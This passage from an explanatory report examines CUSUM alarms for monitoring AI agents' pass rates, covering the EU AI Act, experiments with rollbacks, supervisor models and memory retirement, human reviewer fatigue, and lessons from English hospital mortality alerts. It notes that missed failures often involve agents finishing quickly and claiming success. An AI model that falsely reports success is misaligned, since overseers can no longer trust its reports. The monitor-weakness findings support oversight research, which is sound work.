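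Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must also monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. Weber and Taneja note that Article 14, on human oversight, requires the people in charge to be able to understand and monitor the system, intervene, and override it. They do not claim that their own design satisfies Article 14.

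None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the listed fields, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. Most of these rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026.

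The Act doesn't require CUSUM or set a failure rate at which a system must stop. An alarm on an agent that answers questions about parcel deliveries would normally have no consequences under these articles. But if an agent that screens job applicants starts to reject qualified people more often, a confirmed alarm could give the employer reason to think that applicants' rights are at risk. The employer would then have to suspend the agent, even if the employer had calculated that keeping it running would cost less. The saved record would show when the employer first had the evidence.

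## Experiments in which an alarm triggers an intervention

Even when an alarm is accurate, intervening may not improve results. An intervention may rescue some failing runs, but false alarms also interrupt runs that would have succeeded, so researchers have to compare the final results with and without the intervention. Most experiments that make this comparison monitor the steps within a single run. One applies CUSUM to graded results over many uses, but an alarm retires an agent's saved memories and leaves the agent in service.

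### Runs rescued and runs broken

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured the harm from false alarms most directly, although their alarm was not a CUSUM. They trained a small language model as a critic to predict during a run whether the agent would fail. On tasks it hadn't seen, the critic ranked failing cases above successful ones about 94% of the time. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the software either undid the agent's last step and let it try again, or added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per run.

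Most of the agents did worse with the intervention, even though the critic was accurate. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64% correct to 38.5% under the best version of the intervention. Qwen-3-8B lost about two percentage points, and GLM-4.7 had no net change. All three models got worse on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks. The only gains came on ALFWorld, a simulated household where the models failed at least 84% of the time without the intervention. The largest gain was Qwen-3-8B's, from 5.8% to 8.6%.

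A short formula accounts for this pattern. Let $p$ be the failure rate without intervention, $r$ the share of failures that the intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of successes that it breaks. The success rate then changes by

$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d,$$

which is positive only if $p$ exceeds $d/(r+d)$. In a 50-task trial on ALFWorld, the intervention rescued about 12% of Qwen's failures and broke about 56% of its successes. At those rates, it helps only an agent that fails more than 82% of the time. Qwen failed 89% of the trial tasks, so the formula correctly predicted a small gain.

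In one comparison on HotPotQA, Qwen answered 57% of questions correctly without intervention, 51% when the critic triggered rollbacks and 49% when the software triggered them equally often at random. Most of the harm therefore came from interrupting the agent at all. Even a perfect critic, which interrupted only runs that would otherwise fail, would have added just 4 to 8 points across the three models. All the broken runs on HotPotQA involved an intervention in the first two steps, when the agent was about to answer correctly. Vasudev and colleagues recommend avoiding such early interventions and running a trial of 50 to 100 tasks, with and without the intervention, before deploying it.

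### A CUSUM alarm on desktop tasks

*CURA* tests a CUSUM alarm on an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent, built on the model qwen3.7-plus, completed 290 of the 361 tasks it attempted from OSWorld. This benchmark tests work in ordinary programs such as browsers and spreadsheets.

After each step, the monitor combines six measurements into a risk value. These measurements include the number of tokens the agent produced, how often its reasoning contains phrases such as "not working", and whether the screen still shows anything new. A CUSUM adds up the risk values after subtracting an allowance of 0.5 from each, and starts from zero in every run.

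The researchers used only successful runs to set the threshold, choosing it so that, with 95% confidence, no more than a given share of them would trigger an alarm. The false-alarm rate here is this share of successful runs, whereas for a stream of graded runs the measure is the time to a false alarm. With the limit at 10%, the alarm detected 42.3% of failures (30 runs), a median of 31 steps before the run ended. It also went off in 6.6% of successful runs (19 runs), so about two in five alarms were false.

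Failing runs tend to be long, so the researchers also tried two simpler triggers, a CUSUM on the token count alone and an alarm after a fixed number of steps.

| Limit on false alarms | Six measurements | Token count | Step count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% of failures detected | 27% | 18% |
| 10% | 41% | 34% | 34% |
| 20% | 56% | 38% | 47% |

The figures for the six measurements come from runs held out of the calibration, so these figures are at a slight disadvantage. At the 10% limit, the full monitor caught only about five more of the 71 failures than a rule that raised an alarm at step 40. A team without the staff to build the full monitor could reasonably start with a step limit.

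All three triggers are best suited to failures in which the agent struggles for a long time. The full monitor caught 61% of failures on tasks that involved several programs, but only 22% of those in the browser and none of the five failures in the media player and word processor. In the failures it missed, the agent usually finished quickly and claimed success.

### What calling a stronger model achieved

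For the intervention test, the researchers allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 20%. When the alarm went off, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, read the task, the plan, the recent steps and the screen. It then gave the agent a short correction or made it plan again, at most twice per run. The researchers reran 70 of the failed tasks this way. The alarm went off in 38 of them, and 23 of the 70 succeeded.

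In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 5 wrote the plan from the start for every failed task. This also rescued 23 tasks, but the alarm method needed the stronger model on only about half as many tasks. However, the stronger model had a different job in each method, and each method rescued six tasks that the other did not. The researchers did not test having the supervisor step in at random moments, so we can't tell how much the timing of the alarm mattered.

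The alarm had also flagged 46 of the 290 successful runs. The researchers reran those tasks with the supervisor available, and 38 succeeded again. Overall, the agent gained 23 tasks and lost 8, which raised the number of successes from 290 (80.3%) to 305 (84.5%).

This probably overstates the benefit. An agent's results vary from one attempt to the next, and *CURA* notes that chance could account for 13 of the 23 recoveries. The researchers reran all but one of the failed tasks, and kept the original result for the 244 successes that had no alarm. Chance could therefore turn many failures into successes, but few successes into failures. A fairer test would rerun every task both with and without the supervisor.

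Stopping the agent at the alarm turned far more successes into failures than correcting it did. The researchers replayed the recorded runs with a threshold that flagged 10% of successful runs, and ended each run when its alarm went off. This saved 28% of the tokens but reduced the success rate from 80.3% to 72.3%. When the supervisor intervened instead, most of the flagged successful runs still succeeded.

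The supervisor turned 33% of failures into successes and 2.8% of successes into failures. By Vasudev and colleagues' formula, such a supervisor would help an agent that fails more than about 8% of the time. This threshold rises to about 13% if the calculation leaves out the 13 recoveries that chance could explain and two losses in which the supervisor never intervened.

If these rates applied to the agent in the running example, the supervisor would make almost no difference at a 10% failure rate, with an effect between a loss of 0.4 points and a gain of 0.8 points. If the failure rate rose to 20%, the gain would be between 1.2 and 4.4 points. A team could therefore leave the supervisor off in normal times and let a CUSUM alarm on the pass rate turn it on.

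Nobody appears to have tested this combination. One weakness is that a provider's change to the model could lower the pass rate and make the alarm inside each run unreliable at the same time. When the desktop agent was given a stronger planner but kept the old threshold, its false-alarm rate tripled. After a model change, the team would have to recalibrate the alarm inside each run before relying on it.

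### Rolling an agent back to a checkpoint

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) uses three CUSUMs at once. A small network trained on healthy runs predicts the next step's text, token uncertainty and action data, and a separate CUSUM accumulates the prediction errors for each. The alarm depends on the highest of the three scores. Averaging them instead could hide a change that affects only one.

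Dubey tested the alarm with automatic repair on 25 live runs, five for each of five types of injected failure. In one round of tests, all 21 alarms led to a repair attempt, but the attempts fixed only four of the five runs in which the agent drifted from its goal, and none of the runs with other failures. When a tool was broken, trying again produced the same bad result. The alarm was still useful for agents stuck in a loop, because it ended their runs after 10 steps instead of 30.

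Every one of the 25 runs contained an injected failure, so this test can't show how many correct runs the repairs would break.

The study's much better headline result, a repair rate of 45%, came from an experiment that used simple checking programs and no CUSUM. The programs recalculated totals from the tool results and confirmed that the agent had made every required call. Across 120 tasks, they flagged 55 wrong answers and no correct ones. The software then reran the agent from the last step at which it had gathered facts.

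| What the agent received after the rollback | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing, only a fresh attempt | 16% |
| An instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| The failed check and the values found | 36% |

The fresh attempt fixed about one wrong answer in six by chance, so it is an essential comparison for the other methods. Naming the failed check was the only addition that clearly did better than the fresh attempt after Dubey corrected for testing several methods. It raised the overall success rate from 52% to 73% without making any correct runs fail.

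The statistical monitor would have done worse as the trigger. On the same tasks, it caught 54% of the failures (about 31) but also flagged 11 of the 63 correct runs. It can't identify a failed check, so the best message it could send is probably the general instruction to check the work. At a 36% repair rate, that message would fix about 11 failed runs, but it would also interrupt the 11 correct ones. Whether this was a net gain would depend on how many of the interrupted runs stayed correct.

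Dubey also limited the injected failures to types that a program could verify, such as loops and chains of tool errors. Of 30 runs without injected failures, 11 still failed. Seven of those stopped silently without finishing, which the monitor could not detect, and it caught only one of three invented figures. Even after recalibration for these runs, it raised false alarms on 36% of healthy ones. A monitor calibrated on Qwen flagged 75% of healthy runs when Dubey applied it to an agent using Llama, and it ranked failures no better than chance.

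Dubey also mentions AgentTether, a system that diagnoses failed runs and repeats them with guidance. It repaired 59% of failed banking tasks, but the agents and tasks differ too much to compare this figure directly with Dubey's 45%.

### Retiring memories that give wrong answers

Zhou and colleagues' memory experiments, described earlier, come closest to automatic suspension based on a pass/fail stream. Each memory has its own CUSUM, tuned to the memory's normal failure rate and its failure rate when outdated. When the score reaches the threshold, the software retires the memory, and the agent goes back to looking up the facts step by step.

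A new memory first runs in shadow mode while the software checks its answers. The agent starts to rely on it only after the results show that it is more useful than working out each answer from scratch, considering both accuracy and cost.

In one example, a memory went into service after 33 checked answers. A database edit then reduced its accuracy from 100% to 37%, and CUSUM retired it after four more checked answers. By then it had given 29 outdated answers. Under the vote counters that existing memory systems use, the same memory was still in service at the end of the stream and had given 2,427 outdated answers.

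The table shows the overall results for Qwen3-8B when nobody told the system about the edits.

| Treatment of memories | Correct answers | Outdated answers per 10,000 queries | Model calls per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use them | 37.9% | 0 | 3.26 |
| Use at once, never retire | 53.4% | 1,290 | 1.45 |
| Use until a vote counter retires them | 61.3% | 967 | 1.75 |
| Use at once, retire on a CUSUM alarm | 63.2% | 573 | 1.58 |
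| Test first, retire on a CUSUM alarm | 65.0% | 70 | 2.52 |

Testing memories before use mattered as much as retiring them when a CUSUM alarm fired. When the agent used memories without testing them first, adding CUSUM retirement raised accuracy by almost ten points with little extra computation. Adding the test removed most of the remaining outdated answers but required about 60% more model calls.

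Small declines are harder to handle. A counter that weights successes and failures equally is slow to detect a rise in a memory's failure rate from 5% to 25%. Without a floor at zero, the counter may never respond, because the memory still succeeds more often than it fails and keeps building up credit. Zhou and colleagues calculated the chance of never retiring such a memory for two existing designs, and found it was at least 50% for one and at least 89% for the other.

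However, better detection didn't always produce better answers. In the Wikidata test, where most changes were small, the vote counters gave three times as many outdated answers as one version of the system with CUSUM, but their overall accuracy was 3.5 points higher. Slightly outdated memories were still more accurate than fresh lookups, which the CUSUM version used more often.

Zhou and colleagues also tested announcing some edits to the system in advance. One method discarded a memory whenever a change to its facts was announced. With 80% of edits announced, this method gave 125 outdated answers per 10,000 queries on its own and 13 when CUSUM also monitored for unannounced changes. *Recursive Governance* proposes suspending an agent at every new model release, which would also miss some changes because providers sometimes change a model without announcing it.

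### From one memory to a whole agent

Several features of the memory experiments made automatic retirement easier than suspending an agent would be. The declines were mostly large, and a program could check every graded answer exactly. Retiring a memory affected only one kind of question, and the agent could immediately answer those questions another way. The software could also fix the problem by building a new memory from current facts, whereas suspending an agent stops its failures without repairing anything.

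No published experiment seems to have let a CUSUM alarm suspend a working agent and then measured the effects on its users. In the experiments on single runs, each alarm affects only one task and the next run starts normally, so they don't show how much work piles up during a suspension or how long staff take to find the cause. Dubey's broken tools show that repair within a run can't always replace suspension. If every attempt calls the same broken tool, the agent will keep failing until someone fixes the tool.

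Zhou and colleagues' rule for when a memory is worth using can be adapted to a whole agent. A memory is worth using if its accuracy exceeds

$$a - \frac{m-1}{L},$$

where $a$ is the accuracy of working out the answer afresh, $m$ is the number of steps that takes, and $L$ is the cost of a wrong answer, measured in steps. The fraction is the value of the work that the memory saves.

For an agent, $a$ is the pass rate of its replacement, and the fraction is the replacement's extra cost per task divided by the cost of a failure. Suppose staff complete 97% of tasks correctly but cost \$3 more per task than the agent, and each failed task costs \$20. The break-even pass rate is $0.97 - 3/20$, or 82%. A confirmed fall in the agent's pass rate from 90% to 80% would justify suspending it, but a fall to 85% would not, even though the alarm was correct. If a failure cost \$200, the break-even pass rate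 would be 95.5%, so the team should not have been using the agent even at 90%.

To make this comparison, a team needs the fallback's pass rate on the same kinds of task, which it may not have measured. A fallback that rarely runs may also do worse when it suddenly has to handle all the tasks.

### How well people catch bad actions

Approval routing works only if reviewers recognise the actions they should stop. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of those actions are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

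In a test with dangerous commands, testers stopped 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while an automatic classifier stopped 89%, according to the software vendor Hyrax. Hightower (2026) attributes these figures to a study by Anthropic. Anthropic used the comparison to support its decision to let the classifier replace most approval prompts, so an independent replication would be valuable.

The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed level, which suggests that the later commands were not simply harder to recognise. Fatigue can explain the decline, but not why the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands when they were fresh.

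If reviewers catch ordinary mistakes at the same 13.6% rate, approval routing would reduce a 20% failure rate only to about 17%. The 80% catch rate in the earlier example would then be far too optimistic. Reviewers who know a task well may do better, but a team should measure their performance before relying on it.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated reviewer fatigue. In the model, a reviewer is perfect for the first 25 decisions and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further decision, down to a minimum of 20%. With 125 proposed actions, sending the riskiest 64% to the reviewer let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending all 125 let 57% of the dangerous ones through, because reviewing harmless actions made the reviewer less reliable.

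The result has this shape because the simulation assumes that reviewers tire, and Turan did not test real reviewers. The simulation also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, which is much more generous than the 17% in the coding test. Still, it gives a reason to send only the riskiest actions to human reviewers while an alarm is open.

Some users turn off approval prompts when they get too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the actions were approved automatically. Some users had chosen this to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Other prompts showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files, so reading them carefully would not have helped much.

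These studies concern requests to approve single actions, which can arrive hundreds of times a day. None measures how staff respond to false CUSUM alarms, which would be much rarer. The fleet of 200 agents in the earlier example would produce about five false alarms a day at a threshold of 5. The evidence on fatigue therefore applies more to routing actions for approval after an alarm than to investigating the alarm.

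Investigators can also make mistakes when they aren't tired. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defects, and they thought their checks were sufficient. Someone investigating a CUSUM alarm could make the same mistake by rerunning a fixed test suite that doesn't cover the failing requests.

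The amount of review an agent needs also depends on more than its pass rate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one system needed humans to review 39.2% of its work, while the other needed them to review 29.6%. A plausible reason is that one system gave better warning of which answers were wrong.

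Better displays may not make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. To find out whether its reviewers are effective, a team should therefore include some known bad actions among the requests and count how many the reviewers stop.

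## What hospital monitoring shows about acting on CUSUM alarms

English hospitals have received CUSUM alarms about deaths since 2007, far longer than anyone has monitored AI agents. Each patient either survives or dies, so the data resemble an agent's passes and failures. Researchers have also studied what investigators found after the alarms and whether deaths fell.

### The English mortality alerts

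A research unit at Imperial College London runs the alert system. It keeps a separate CUSUM for each of 122 diagnoses and procedures at each of about 135 trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals. The scores use Steiner and colleagues' risk-adjusted formula, so the death of a very sick patient adds less to the CUSUM than the death of a patient who was likely to survive.

The unit wanted few false alarms, because too many would make hospitals lose confidence in the system. Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018) report in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* that each threshold allows a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year. With more than 16,000 charts, even this strict limit produces 16 or 17 false alarms a year. They estimated that chance alone could explain 49 (19%) of the 255 alerts between January 2011 and November 2013.

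*National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) describes a monitoring unit that reviews each alarm before notifying the hospital trust. The unit withholds the alarm if the expected number of deaths was below five, or if the trust has had the same alert in the past nine months. Otherwise, it sends the trust's chief executive a letter with the chart, the numbers of actual and expected deaths, and several possible explanations, including chance, data errors and an unusual mix of patients. The regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), gets a copy of every alert and decides whether to ask for an investigation.

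Between April 2007 and October 2016, the system generated 860 alerts, and the unit sent 654 of them to trusts. An early alert helped trigger the first investigation of Stafford Hospital, which uncovered severe failings in emergency care and led to a public inquiry.

The letter came a median of 15 weeks after a score crossed its threshold, partly because the unit had to wait for hospital data. The regulator then kept the case open for a median of 23 weeks.

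### What the investigations found

Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues examined the regulator's files on 204 alerts from 2011 to 2013. The regulator had pursued 154 of them. Hospitals usually responded by reviewing patients' notes, with a median of 24 patients per review.

| Hospital's finding | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with care | 51 | 33% |
| Problems with both care and coding | 55 | 36% |
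| Coding problems only | 22 | 14% |
| Unusual case mix | 3 | 2% |
| No improvement required | 17 | 11% |
| No review or no stated cause | 6 | 4% |

Coding means converting a patient's notes into standard codes for illnesses and treatments. If a hospital leaves out a patient's other illnesses, the model underestimates the risk of death, and the CUSUM rises too much when the patient dies. Coding problems turned up in half of the investigations. For an agent, the equivalent check is to have people regrade a sample of failed runs and confirm that the logs are complete. This takes an hour or two, so it should come before the 200 fresh tests.

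The hospitals found problems with care in 69% of the investigations, but this doesn't mean 69% of the alarms were correct. The reviewers knew about the alarm and were looking for faults, and nobody reviewed comparison notes from hospitals without an alarm. Cecil and colleagues cite earlier research that judged about 5% of hospital deaths potentially avoidable and found such deaths in every hospital it sampled. At that rate, a review of 24 deaths has about a 71% chance of finding at least one avoidable death, even in an ordinary hospital. The hospitals thought poor care might have affected patients' outcomes in only 25% of the investigations.

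The table has no category for chance. If chance caused 19% of these alerts, about 30 of the 154 investigations had no new problem to find. But the hospitals reported only case mix or no need for improvement in 20 cases, so some false alarms probably ended with a plausible but irrelevant explanation. Hospitals also produced action plans after 11 alerts where they had found no fault in care or coding.

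Engineers investigating an agent can easily make the same mistake. An agent that fails 10% of its runs always has failures to explain, and anyone who reads 24 of them will find something to fix. One safeguard is to mix failures from before and after the suspected change and have someone classify them without seeing the dates. If a fault is equally common in both groups, it doesn't explain the alarm.

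Hospitals reported care problems for 52% of conditions with repeated alerts within a year, compared with 75% of those with a single alert. A persistent fault should produce repeated alerts, but so should a risk model that always underestimates the risk at a particular hospital. The groups were small, and hospitals may have looked less carefully the second time. If an agent keeps triggering alarms but fresh tests keep showing no problem, the team should recheck the baseline.

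### Deaths fell before the letters arrived

If the alerts led to better care, deaths should have fallen afterwards. Cecil, Bottle and colleagues tracked deaths around 172 alerts at 93 trusts, from a year before each alert to almost two years after. The table shows average monthly deaths for the diagnosis or procedure that caused the alert.

| Period | Actual deaths | Expected deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
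| First three months of the year before the alert | 2.42 | 1.86 | 1.30 |
| Last three months, including the month of the alert | 3.77 | 1.99 | 1.89 |
| Months 1–3 after the alert | 2.49 | 1.93 | 1.29 |
| Months 10–12 after | 2.20 | 1.93 | 1.14 |
| Months 22–23 after | 1.89 | 1.79 | 1.06 |

Cecil and colleagues report that the ratio of actual to predicted risk of death rose by 5% per month before the alert and fell by 61% over the next nine months. The 61% fall seems to be measured against the level the ratio would have reached if it had kept rising by 5% per month. In their table, the ratio fell by about 40% between the last three months before the alert and months 10–12 after it.

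Most of this improvement came too early for the letters to have caused it. Deaths were 89% above the expected number just before the alarm and 29% above it in the three months after the alarm. The letters went out 13 to 22 weeks after the alarm, so about two-thirds of the excess had disappeared before they arrived.

Some hospitals may have noticed the problem in their own data and acted early. *Evaluation of a national surveillance system for mortality alerts* (Aylin, Bottle and colleagues, 2018), the report on the wider evaluation, describes interviews at a sample of trusts that support this. The other likely explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. An alarm usually follows a stretch of bad luck, whether or not there is a real problem, and there is no reason to expect the bad luck to continue.

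The effect can be large. In the running example, the agent's true failure rate stays at 10%, but when its CUSUM raises a false alarm, the agent will typically have failed slightly more than 20% of its runs since the score last left zero. It will then fail about 10% of its next few hundred runs. If an engineer rewrites the agent's instructions on the day of the alarm, the failure rate will seem to halve, even if the new instructions make no difference.

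The study had no control group, so it can't separate these explanations. Cecil and colleagues considered comparing against hospitals without alerts, or against other conditions at the same hospital, but rejected both as poor comparisons. They also left out repeat alerts, which are more likely to come from lasting problems, so the remaining cases may have been those most likely to improve anyway. They largely ruled out changes in coding after the alert, because these changes altered the relative risk by only 1% to 5% in the two conditions they checked.

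Aylin and colleagues give some reasons to think the alerts are informative. Alerts were associated with overcrowding, staffing levels and patient satisfaction, and hospital staff considered them useful. But the Imperial unit that runs the system helped evaluate it and receives funding from a company that sells hospital analytics. Researchers from outside Imperial also worked on the evaluation, which reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it.

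### Bristol and Shipman

Two scandals led British statisticians to ask whether a chart could have given an earlier warning. An unusually high number of babies died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered more than 200 patients before his arrest in 1998.

In 1999 the public inquiry into Bristol commissioned analyses of the hospital's results. According to Cecil and colleagues, the Imperial researchers confirmed serious concerns about the surgery and showed that routine hospital records could help reveal such problems. This work led to the mortality alerts.

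The Imperial researchers also tried to pick out one dangerous doctor among many ordinary ones, which is harder than confirming a problem at a hospital already under suspicion. They applied CUSUM to past deaths among the patients of 1,009 GPs, including Shipman, from 1993 to 1999. According to evidence given to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later inquiry into baby deaths at another English hospital, Shipman and 11 other GPs crossed the threshold. Those 11 worked in areas with more care homes for the elderly than average, which probably explains their higher death rates.

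A news report, *Shipman repeat ‘could be avoided by monitoring’*, puts the number over the threshold at 33. The figure of 12 is probably lower because it applies to a chart set to detect only very large increases.

The chart flagged 12 doctors, and 11 of them were innocent. Those 11 were only about 1% of the innocent doctors monitored. Shipman's score was not the most extreme. Automatically suspending everyone over the threshold would have stopped a murderer but also taken 11 other doctors away from their patients. Checking where the patients had died would have quickly revealed the care-home explanation. Similarly, an agent that receives an unusual share of hard requests can trigger an alarm even if the agent itself has not become worse.

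Guthrie and Love were less optimistic about monitoring GPs. In their simulation of three years of monitoring, CUSUM was the most sensitive method, but its chance of detecting a murderer was reliably above 50% only when there were at least 10 extra deaths a year. It also raised false alarms in more than 15% of cases. They concluded that monitoring could at best be a backstop and recommended reforming death certification instead. Likewise, if an agent could do serious harm in a single action, checking that action is more important than charting the agent's pass rate.

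St George's Hospital in London stopped heart transplants in September 2000 after a run of deaths, though not because of a CUSUM alarm. Researchers later applied seven tests to the programme's 371 transplants since 1986, and all seven indicated high mortality at some point. At the end of the series, only three of them, including CUSUM, still showed deaths above the benchmark. Because different tests can give different results, a team should choose its test and the failure rate that justifies suspension before it sees a bad run of results.

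### A faster system for maternity units

England's newest CUSUM system takes almost the opposite approach to the mortality alerts. In *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns* (2025), NHS England announced the national rollout of the Maternity Outcomes Signal System (MOSS), which monitors stillbirths and newborn deaths among full-term babies. The data update daily, and staff receive an email as soon as a score crosses a threshold.

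The design rate is twice the national rate, and there are two thresholds, amber and red. Under NHS England's operating procedures, a signal at either threshold requires the unit's leaders to check the safety of the labour ward within eight working days. A hospital executive must approve the result. After a red signal, someone from outside the trust must also challenge the findings. Units must practise the check at least once a year.

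MOSS does not adjust for mothers' ethnicity or deprivation. NHS England's *Annex 5* argues that an adjustment could hide real problems, and that the available data would not support a good one. *Annex 5* also accepts that hospitals specialising in babies with heart defects may trigger signals more often. This is reasonable because a signal only starts a check. If a signal closed a ward, those hospitals would be penalised for accepting the hardest cases.

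NHS England says an amber signal means 95% confidence that the increase is real, and a red signal means 99%. Its *Annex 4* shows that these percentages come from average times to false alarm of 20 and 100 periods. These averages don't give the probability that a particular alarm is correct. The charts appear to use monthly periods, so a unit with no problem would get its first amber signal after about 20 months on average.

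This also weakens the main evidence for MOSS. NHS England says the system would have signalled at East Kent, Shrewsbury and Telford, Leeds and Nottingham, all of which later had serious incidents. But if the periods are months, roughly 95% of units with no problem would also produce an amber signal within five years, and about 45% would produce a red one. To judge the claim, readers would need the dates and levels of the signals, and the number other units would have had. NHS England says it has validated MOSS to avoid excessive signals, but doesn't give these details.

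Frequent false alarms may still be acceptable, because the check takes days and does not interrupt care. The mortality alerts can lead to months of work and involve a regulator, which justifies a much higher threshold.

The score resets to zero after a red signal so it can respond quickly to new deaths. NHS England's *Annex 3* warns that the reset doesn't mean the problem has gone away. A dashboard for agents should keep an alarm open until a person closes it, even if the score has reset.

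### How agents differ from hospitals

The hospital record supports checking the data first, confirming the decline before imposing a sanction, and estimating how many false alarms to expect across all the charts. Teams running AI agents have better ways to confirm a decline than hospitals do, and more responses to choose from.

Hospital investigators can't treat the same patients again to find out whether care has got worse, so they have to reread old notes, knowing how each case ended. A team monitoring an AI agent can instead give it hundreds of new tasks in an afternoon and hide from the grader which version produced each answer. The team can also run the old and repaired versions on the same new tasks, so that regression to the mean doesn't make a useless repair look effective.

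A company with many agents could test its response policy. When alarms concern harmless mistakes, it could randomly choose which agents to repair immediately and which to leave for a week, then compare their failure rates. Both groups would have had the same kind of bad luck before the alarm, so a later difference would show what the repairs achieved. The same experiment would be much harder to justify in hospitals, because it would mean leaving some with excess deaths alone.

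An agent is also easier to suspend than a hospital department. Closing an emergency department sends patients to other hospitals and may lead to deaths, whereas a team can switch an agent off or back on in minutes. Hospitals' slow procedures are therefore a poor guide to how long an agent team should wait. If an agent's mistakes are very harmful and staff or another system can take over, it may be sensible to suspend the agent before confirming the alarm.

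Hospitals have different staff and equipment, so they rarely all decline suddenly on the same day, but agents that share a model can all get worse at once. In the earlier fleet of 200 agents, chance produces about five false alarms a day at a threshold of 5. If the alarms were independent, 15 or more in one day would happen by chance about once in 12 years. When that many occur, the team should look for a shared cause, such as the model, a tool or the grader, before investigating each agent separately.

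Shared failures also make the fleet's average a risky baseline. MOSS compares each unit with a national rate from the past three years, and the Imperial unit updates its risk model annually. Both methods work well for finding a hospital that is worse than the others, but a slow decline everywhere would gradually shift the baseline too. If a company compares each agent only with the current fleet average, a change by the provider that harms every agent equally will raise no alarm. Each agent therefore needs a fixed baseline from its own past results, even if the company also compares agents with one another.
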